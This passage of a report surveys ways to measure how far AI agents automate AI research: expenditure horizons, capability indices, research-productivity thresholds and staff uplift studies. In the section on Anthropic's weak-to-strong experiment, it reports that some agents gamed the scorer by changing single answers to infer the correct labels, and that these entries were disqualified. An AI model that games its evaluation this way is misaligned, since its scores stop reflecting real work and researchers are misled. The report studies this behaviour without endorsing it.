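The curves cross at about $11,100, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A second $5,000 of agent work adds only 1.5 percentage points, because the first $5,000 has already produced most of the easy improvements.

In this model, the horizon is also shorter if agents have already worked on the problem. If another agent had already spent $3,600 on the tree in the example, an identical agent would have a horizon of zero. Earlier human work doesn't change the horizon, because people pick high and low apples in equal proportion. METR's starting point, record 78, already contained some improvements made by agents, so its horizons are probably shorter than they would be on code that only people had worked on.

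Other evidence partly supports the model. METR says that the agents' progress typically flattened, as the model predicts. It also says that newer agents kept making roughly equal gains with each doubling of spending, at least into the thousands of dollars, which is slower than people's steady progress but doesn't imply a fixed ceiling. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining computation on retries and debugging.

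Some agents also stop too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the agents left more than half of their API budgets unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. METR's software therefore pushed its agents to continue. A flat curve may reflect poor use of the budget as well as a limit on what the agent can find.

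Comparing how much computation different agents used does not give a cost curve either, because it does not show what any one agent would have achieved with more or less. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained models that people then rated, and the agents that used more chip-hours got slightly worse ratings on average.

The apple-picking model also implies that agents bring one-time jumps in progress rather than a permanently faster rate. Once an agent has made the easy improvements, people resume at the same proportional pace as before, until a better agent arrives. If a new model appeared every three months and each added a 1.5% speed-up to the speedrun, the progress multiplier would be less than 1.1, because people have been adding roughly 18% every three months. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and each human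 discovery can open up new work for agents.

In the same essay, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week, and in other cases by as much as a professional would in a month. METR's best result was well below both, since $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work at $150 an hour, or less than three working days.

### What an agent saves

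The expenditure horizon overstates how much money an agent is worth, because a sensible laboratory would not keep paying the agent until people caught up. It would stop once another dollar bought as much progress from people as from the agent. In the apple-picking model, this happens when spending on the agent reaches

*y* = (1/*a*) × ln[*λ*(*a* − *h*) / ((1 − *λ*)*h*)].

In the example, *y* is about $3,600. By then the agent has found 16.7% of the apples, which would have cost $9,100 with people. The saving is $5,500, half of the $11,100 horizon. With a total budget of $20,000, switching to people at this point finds 40% of the apples, compared with 33% for people alone and 20% for the agent alone.

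A change in prices can also affect the horizon and the saving differently. If the agent in the example cost half as much to run, its horizon would rise only from $11,100 to $11,200, because its curve is already flat where the two curves cross. The saving would rise from $5,500 to $7,600. Someone who followed only the horizon would miss most of the benefit of cheaper tokens and chips. METR accepts that the saving is closer to an agent's economic value, but considers the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

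METR's survey of measures includes simpler comparisons too. For the same example they give quite different impressions of the agent:

| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of $5,000 | Agent 18%, people 10% |
| Cost of a fixed score of 10% | Agent $1,400, people $5,300 |
| Human cost divided by agent cost at that score | 3.8 |
| The same ratio at a score of 18% | 2.2 |
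| Expenditure horizon | $11,100 |
| Cost saving | $5,500 |

Some research tasks, such as fixing a fault in a training run, either succeed or fail, so they have no continuous score. For these, Erol and colleagues proposed cost-of-pass in 2025, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, its cost-of-pass is $50. A person who charges $150 per attempt and always succeeds is three times as expensive.

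This assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. If checking each of the agent's attempts costs $20, its cost-of-pass rises to $250, and the person becomes cheaper. The formula also assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success. An agent that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has the same average success rate, but retrying will never solve those nine. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem and choose the cheapest model or human expert for each one.

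### Two comparisons at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two results that seem much more favourable to agents. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. At METR's wage, those hours would cost $600 to $1,200.

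One point on the human curve is not enough to calculate a horizon, and Anthropic gives no cost for the agents' runs. If people could repeat a fourfold gain every four to eight hours, they would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours, but they might run out of easy gains well before that. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not represent a speed-up of real training. METR's agents gained at most 1.5% on code that dozens of people had already optimised. The difference in starting code probably explains more of the gap between the two results than the difference in models does.

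The other comparison, which has clearer costs, concerns weak-to-strong supervision. This means training a strong model with only a weaker model as teacher, and it stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

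Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The two people's time cost about $16,800 if they worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour. On that assumption, the agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar amount of money.

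The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. They tuned earlier methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could build on the people's code. The $18,000 also excludes the work of designing the tests, which Wen and colleagues say took substantial effort. And Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most AI safety research lacks.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this to work out the correct labels, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. On tasks the agents had not seen, the best remaining method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but the second-best made coding performance worse.

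When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had originally scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better test might have shown a larger gain. So far, the $18,000 has paid for a result on two small models, without a demonstrated improvement to a product.

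An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), puts the cost of AI labour even lower, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But the $4 covers only the model's tokens, not the chips for its experiments, which made up most of the cost in METR's trial. The agents' best methods beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

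### Lumpy progress, costly checks and prior knowledge

The expenditure horizon works best when people make steady progress. Suppose a person spends $20,000 without success and then finds a change worth 8%. The average cost is $2,500 for each 1%, the same as in METR's trial. But an agent that gained 1.2% for $3,000 and then got stuck would be ahead of that person at every budget up to $20,000. Its horizon would be $20,000 measured against that person and $3,000 against the average. Research that depends on occasional breakthroughs has this problem. The speedrun mostly avoids it because no record since January 2025 contributed more than 8%.

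Checking an improvement must also be cheap. A run of the speedrun takes less than two minutes, so 40 repetitions on eight chips use under eight chip-hours and cost about $20. METR notes that developers may not know whether a change to the pre-training of a leading model works until they have spent millions of dollars on computation. Wages and tokens are then a small part of the cost, and whether people or agents are cheaper depends on which of them waste fewer large experiments. A trial on the speedrun cannot measure this, because failed experiments there cost almost nothing.

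Agents may also have learned the answers in training. METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements that it remembered from later records. METR discarded those runs and started again from record 78, after which no model showed any knowledge of later records. But METR does not know whether Anthropic or OpenAI trained their models on the speedrun itself. It writes in one place that such training would make the horizon too short and in another that it would overstate the agent's abilities. The second seems more likely, since practice on a task usually helps.

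Most researchers work with AI rather than compete against it, and the trial does not measure what they achieve together. If people choose well when to use an agent, the combination should do better than either alone at every budget, but in METR's earlier research some people did worse with AI help. The human curve may also include some AI help, because it relies on work from a period when many programmers used coding assistants. A proper test would give similar researchers the same budget with and without AI, but METR says such experiments are difficult to organise.

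### When agents win at every budget

The horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. They did not always do so in *TasteVal* (October 2026), which compared AI systems with human experts on research tasks. Costs were the sum of tokens, chip time at $2.50 an hour and people's pay at $119 an hour. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money, so people did not overtake it within the budgets tested. People's results varied widely, and four tasks are a small sample, but agents can evidently reach the limit of this measure on some kinds of research.

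METR's survey suggests switching to the ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score. If a person needs $6,000 to reach a certain score and an agent needs $600, the ratio is 10. The ratio works even when the agent is cheaper at every score, but it has no finite value at a score that no amount of human work would reach.

An agent's cost per improvement, such as dollars per 1% speed-up, can be measured without a comparison to people. But it can fall because the agent has become a better researcher or because its tokens and chips have become cheaper. Separating the two effects requires a price index for AI labour, and the available indices show that price falling at different rates.

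## Capability trends and the research effort behind them

An expenditure horizon covers one research problem at a time. To track a whole field, researchers need a score that stays comparable for years, even though models soon reach the top scores on any single test. The slope of that score over time shows how fast capability is rising. Comparing that rate with the growth of research effort shows how much extra work the rise required and whether AI could do that work itself.

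### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can distinguish between models for only a limited time, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. Epoch AI explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. It assumes the same kind of curve as Zhu's price index:

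expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of results, using Bayesian statistics to show how uncertain each one is.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 88%. The second step adds fewer percentage points than the first, but both are 10 points on the index.

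Models do not all have to take the same tests. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the easy and hard tests. Ho and colleagues gave the method no information about release dates or training computation, so the fairly straight line they found over time was not built into the method.

The index's scale is arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Different anchors would change every slope but not the ratio of one slope to another. We can therefore say that the index rose twice as fast in one period as in another, but not that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

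Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This claim depends on the assumed curve, because hardly any benchmark can test both very weak and very strong models. Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval is as wide as about half a year of recent progress.

### Task length as a scale

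METR's time horizon uses people's working time as its scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks and measured how long skilled people spent on them. The shortest tasks were 66 single steps of software work that took 1 to 30 seconds each. The longest included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

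For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, so a model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data.

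Hours are easier to understand than index points, but they can't measure further progress once models can do the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could then tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. According to Globaia, the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

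### Faster growth after April 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but only by 40% and six months later. The ECI data go back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the growth rate before April 2024 partly depends on them.

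The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described those three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

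This pattern suggests that a new training method caused the acceleration. According to Epoch AI's data, which run to September 2026, the best score among reasoning models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. If AI had been speeding up its own development more and more, the line for reasoning models should have curved upwards.

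A straight line through the best public models could hide a recent change, because it combines companies that may be moving at different speeds and excludes their unreleased models. The ECI and the time horizon also share a bias, because both rely mainly on well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. Reasoning training works best on such tasks, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it might seem.

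### Testing for a doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic looks for acceleration in its own models using a version of the ECI that it adapted from Epoch AI's code. This version appears in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores are not comparable with those on Epoch AI's index.

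The test divides the slope of capability after a chosen date by the slope before it. A ratio of 2 means the company's models are improving twice as fast as they were before that date. In autumn 2026 the published estimates rose quickly, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 in METR's November report.

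The last increase came from adding unreleased models. With so few models after the chosen date, one more can change the result considerably. Suppose a company's scores used to rise by 12 points a year. Ten months after the chosen date, its best released model has gained 15 points, which is 18 points a year and a ratio of 1.5. Adding an internal model that was finished two months later and has gained 23 points in total raises the ratio to 1.9. Including internal models gives a more current picture, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier slope also dates models by when training finished rather than by release.

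The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR uses March 2024 to October 2025, when models were already improving quickly. On Epoch AI's public index, growth of 15 points a year is nearly double the rate before April 2024, but that does not meet Anthropic's standard for a doubling caused by AI. If 15 points a year were the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, progress would have to reach 30 points a year to meet that standard.

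The Indian Express reports that METR's 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with a doubling but also with a considerably smaller change. The argument that AI caused the change depends on other evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions was weak evidence.

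Anthropic now says it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company bases this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The filing's conclusion is therefore partly a forecast, and outsiders cannot yet check it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

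### One trend on three scales

Growth in the time horizon can accelerate when measured in minutes while slowing when measured in doublings, and the ECI can be rescaled in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as exp(ECI), the number *e* raised to the power of a model's ECI score, so linear growth in the ECI is exponential growth in exp(ECI). The table follows a model developer whose ECI rises by 14 points a year. The third column shows effective computation, the training computation that would have been needed without better algorithms, if each log unit of computation (a factor of about 2.7) adds 6.5 ECI points.

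| Year | ECI | Effective computation (first year = 1) | exp(ECI) (first year = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 144 | 8.6 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 158 | 74 | 1.4 trillion |

Progress on the ECI is steady. Measured in effective computation, capability grows by the same multiple each year, so the yearly gain rises from about 8 to 66. Cunningham and colleagues use exp(ECI) because their equations work with percentage changes, so the last column does not mean that models became a million times more useful. They note that this choice does not affect their test for a feedback loop. In their terms, capability accelerates only if its percentage growth rises, so the ECI line must bend upwards.

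Stretching only part of the scale is more serious because it changes the ratio between slopes, which changing the two anchor models could not correct. Suppose the newest benchmarks are calibrated so that a given improvement adds a third more points than it would among older models. A true ratio of 1.5 would then appear as 2, and a company that had sped up by 50% would seem to have doubled its pace.

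### Dividing progress by effort

A steady rise in capability may require more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development divided by the average wage of highly educated workers. If spending rises from $100 million to $300 million while that wage rises from $100,000 to $150,000, the effective number of researchers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. A scientist who earns twice the average counts as two researchers, and money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have paid for.

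Their best-known case is Moore's law, whose doubling about every two years amounts to steady growth of about 35% a year. But keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. Chan and colleagues note that agriculture and drug development have also needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

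One objection is that measuring progress as a percentage produces the decline. Twenty doublings multiply the number of components by about a million, so each researcher in the 2010s added far more components than one in the 1970s. Economists who want to explain steady economic growth naturally use percentage growth, but it is still a choice of scale. The ECI has a similar effect for AI, since equal steps on it correspond to equal multiples of computation.

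Another objection is that larger research workforces duplicate more work. If progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75, for example, 18 times as many researchers do only 8.7 times as much effective work, so productivity falls by a factor of 8.7 rather than 18. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but more slowly. Chip companies also spent research money on goals other than density, such as lower power consumption, so the calculation includes some research effort but omits the progress it produced.

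None of these objections would eliminate an 18-fold rise in research effort. Research productivity could fall much faster in AI than under Moore's law. If effort tripled each year while capability rose steadily, productivity would fall by two-thirds a year. But if AI supplied the extra effort at no additional cost, progress could continue at the same pace or even speed up.

### Measuring effort in AI research

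AI laboratories combine researchers, experiments and AI labour, so a count of people is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as

growth in effort = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity),

added up over the three inputs, with growth in logarithms. The spending shares show how much each input matters if laboratories spend sensibly. A laboratory that could get more progress by moving a dollar from salaries to chips would do so, and it would stop when the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount.

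Subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in total spending can give the same figure. This requires a deflator, and Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing one fits AI research because the price of computation falls quickly while wages do not. Bloom and colleagues' wage deflator, for example, would not account for the falling price of chips.

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on computation and $40 million on staff in one year, then $150 million and $60 million in the next. Over that time, chip time gets 30% cheaper and wages rise by 10%. The last column shows the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in effort, assuming that efficiency triples over the year.

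| Deflator | Growth in research effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 1.9-fold | 1.7 |
| Both prices, weighted by average spending shares | 2.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Chip prices only | 3.0-fold | 1.0 |

This return to research divides by the growth of effort, unlike Bloom and colleagues' research productivity, which divides by its level. With a return of 1, effort has to grow by 10% for every 10% gain in efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. With a higher return, effort can grow more slowly. Chip research had a return of about 5 by this measure, since density grew by about 35% a year while effort grew by about 7%.

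Measuring research effort at real laboratories would require better data than they have published. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers. An older estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, and AI labour's share is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to build their own deflator and publish it with their yearly research spending.

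### The 15% threshold

With these pieces, Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any additional people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if

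return to research × extra effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the last term, they compare models' ECI scores with their training computation and find that scores rise by about 6.5 points per log unit of computation. They assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computation. The middle term must then exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or 0.154, which means about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

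Suppose one turn of the loop makes algorithms 10% more efficient, which raises the ECI by about 0.6 points. With a return of 1, research effort must also grow by 10%, or the next improvement will take longer. If each ECI point raises research effort by 15%, the better AI supplies that extra effort. If each point adds less, the laboratory has to hire people or buy chips to make up the difference.

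Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Averaged over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

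By this estimate, AI supplies a little over half of the extra effort the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, because it is the staff's own judgement. Research effort also depends on experiments, so if labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, an increase of about 4% per ECI point.

### When the verdict reverses

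The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from a study of models up to 2023, and later estimates are higher. The table varies only that rate, with yearly growth in research effort held at threefold and the ECI gain at 6.5 points.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Fourfold uplift (9% per point) | Twofold uplift (4% per point) |
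|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | Too small | Too small |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | Slightly too small | Too small |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Large enough | Too small |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. The fourfold uplift becomes large enough once algorithms improve about sevenfold a year. A twofold uplift remains below the threshold in every row. Kwa (2026) estimates from the growth in code output that researchers' uplift is above two, which is not enough on its own to determine whether the uplift meets the threshold.

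Other evidence on the return to research doesn't settle the question either. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At 6.5 ECI points per log unit, these imply thresholds from 13% down to 8%, a range that includes the 9% estimate. The choice of deflator can matter just as much. In the example above, the threshold would be 15% if the laboratory deflated its spending by chip prices and 9% if it used wages.

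The reversal is less convincing when the other values must also fit the same data. At 6.5 points per log unit, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would by itself raise the ECI by 15 points a year. But the best score has been rising by only 14 points a year, and some of that must have come from larger training runs. Efficiency may therefore be growing less than tenfold a year, or a log unit may add fewer than 6.5 points.

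The condition can be rewritten to show what matters:

effort needed per ECI point = yearly log growth in effort / ECI points a year from better algorithms.

If effort triples every year, the fourfold uplift is large enough only if better algorithms supplied at least 12.7 of the 14 points. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year while efficiency grew tenfold, each log unit added only 3.7 points, and better algorithms supplied about 8.5 points. That raises the threshold to 13%, and the fourfold uplift is again too small. But if leading companies raised their scores with little growth in training computation, the threshold could be as low as 8%. Whether the uplift is large enough therefore depends on recent training budgets, which are mostly unpublished.

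The tenfold case also leaves AI's own contribution out of past research effort, which is inconsistent with counting that contribution when testing the loop. If AI adds 9% to effort for each ECI point, a rise of 14 points a year multiplies effort by about 3.4. Combined with a threefold increase in people and chips, this makes effort grow about tenfold a year. With algorithms also improving tenfold a year, the return to research is 1 and the threshold goes back to 15%.

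### AI's share of research spending

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much effort an ECI point adds. They treat AI labour as the computation used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a quality factor that depends on capability. Research on the trade-off between better models and more computation at run time implies that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the increase in total effort.

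At the upper value, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value, even spending the whole budget on AI labour would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low, so this method suggests the loop is weaker than the fourfold uplift implies. The 15% to 30% range is also uncertain, because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

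Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) derives a similar rule for any field. If machines account for 20% of research spending, making them 1% better at their tasks speeds up progress by 0.2% in the short run. As under Amdahl's law, this effect shrinks as the machines improve, because the tasks people still do take up more of the budget. In one version of his model, machines do half of the tasks at the same cost as people and then become 100 times better. Progress speeds up only 3.3-fold, and the machines' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. That share rises again only when machines take over more tasks.

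Anthropic's recent models may be doing that. The 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each additional point to be growing. Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold uplift for the strongest internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If research effort also doubled between the two models, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as they were less than 4.5 ECI points apart. If labour has a weight of one half, they would have to be less than 2.3 points apart. The internal model has no public ECI score, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the two models are.

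In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that gave some research teams a more capable model than others. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The managers' answers would show how far additional labour can replace experiments, which estimates of staff productivity cannot show.

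## Time saved, code written and work handed over to AI

Capability scores measure what research achieves. Companies also publish figures about the work itself, such as how long tasks take, how much code engineers write and how much of their work they give to AI agents. These figures are quick to collect, whereas a change in a capability trend takes months to confirm. But they don't directly measure progress, and most of them depend on the judgement of staff or an AI model.

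### Timing people with and without AI

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly choose which tasks a person may use AI on, so the two sets of tasks should differ only in whether AI is allowed.

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

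The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown is now a historical result. The models are long out of date, and the programmers knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could give them little help. Their misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions of how fast they work. Nobody knows whether people are still as far off when they use agents that work for hours on their own.

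METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but in February 2026 it said that the design no longer worked. Some programmers would not take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. In the raw results, AI reduced working time by 18% for people who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

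Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would cut five of them to 20 minutes each and leave the rest unchanged, saving a third of the total time. If the programmer leaves those five tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. A programmer might spend 10 minutes giving instructions to an agent, work on something else for two hours and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. The task took two and a half hours from start to finish, but only half an hour of the programmer's time. A company should use the half hour to calculate its labour costs, and the two and a half hours to work out how long the task delayed a training run that depended on it.

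### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but their accuracy depends on how well respondents can judge what they would have done without it. A small survey can also establish little. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based most of its judgement about the model's capability on a survey of 16 staff.

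METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in the possible answers. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In a survey of 16 people, each answer accounts for six percentage points. METR still agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

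In March 2026, Anthropic polled a larger group, asking 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic considers this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or allowed for their own biases.

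The question asked about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. This makes it better than a question about total output, which would include the extra, less valuable jobs that AI makes possible. But it compares Mythos Preview with no AI, and Anthropic's staff already had some AI help in 2024. If that help had made them 1.2 times as productive, a true fourfold uplift in March 2026 would mean they had become 3.3 times as productive since 2024, which is the figure needed to measure acceleration.

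If Anthropic's staff overestimated as much as the programmers in METR's first trial, their reported fourfold uplift would actually be about 2.7-fold. This is only a rough illustration, since the two groups used different tools for different work. METR's survey of May 2026 found lower self-reported gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap may come from differences between the respondents or the questions, so the lower range does not refute Anthropic's poll. Both results also depend on people estimating how they would work without AI, which they no longer do.

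### From code to software that people use

Companies can count code without asking anyone's opinion. At Anthropic, the number of lines each engineer merged into the shared codebase per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer on its own. This timing is good evidence that AI caused the eightfold increase in code merged, but much weaker evidence that anything else increased eightfold.

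The eightfold figure can be checked against the share of code that Claude wrote. If Claude wrote just over 80% of the merged lines, the other lines came to a little under 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. Engineers seem unlikely to be typing more than they used to, especially as one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files generated by other software. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

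AI can write a high share of the code without making engineers much more productive. If an engineer writes as much as before and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 90% and total output is ten times higher. But one guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers in this position would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. For example, if an engineer's output rises eightfold but each extra line is worth a tenth of an original line, the value of the code rises by a factor of 1.7.

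A commit (a saved set of changes to code) may also no longer represent the same amount of work as it did in 2025. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025. By mid-2026, it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Some of the increase must be new software, but some may come from agents saving their work more often than people would.

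New code is useful only once it works and somebody uses it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

| Stage | With AI, compared with without it |
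|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 2.8 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |
| Downloads | no corresponding rise |

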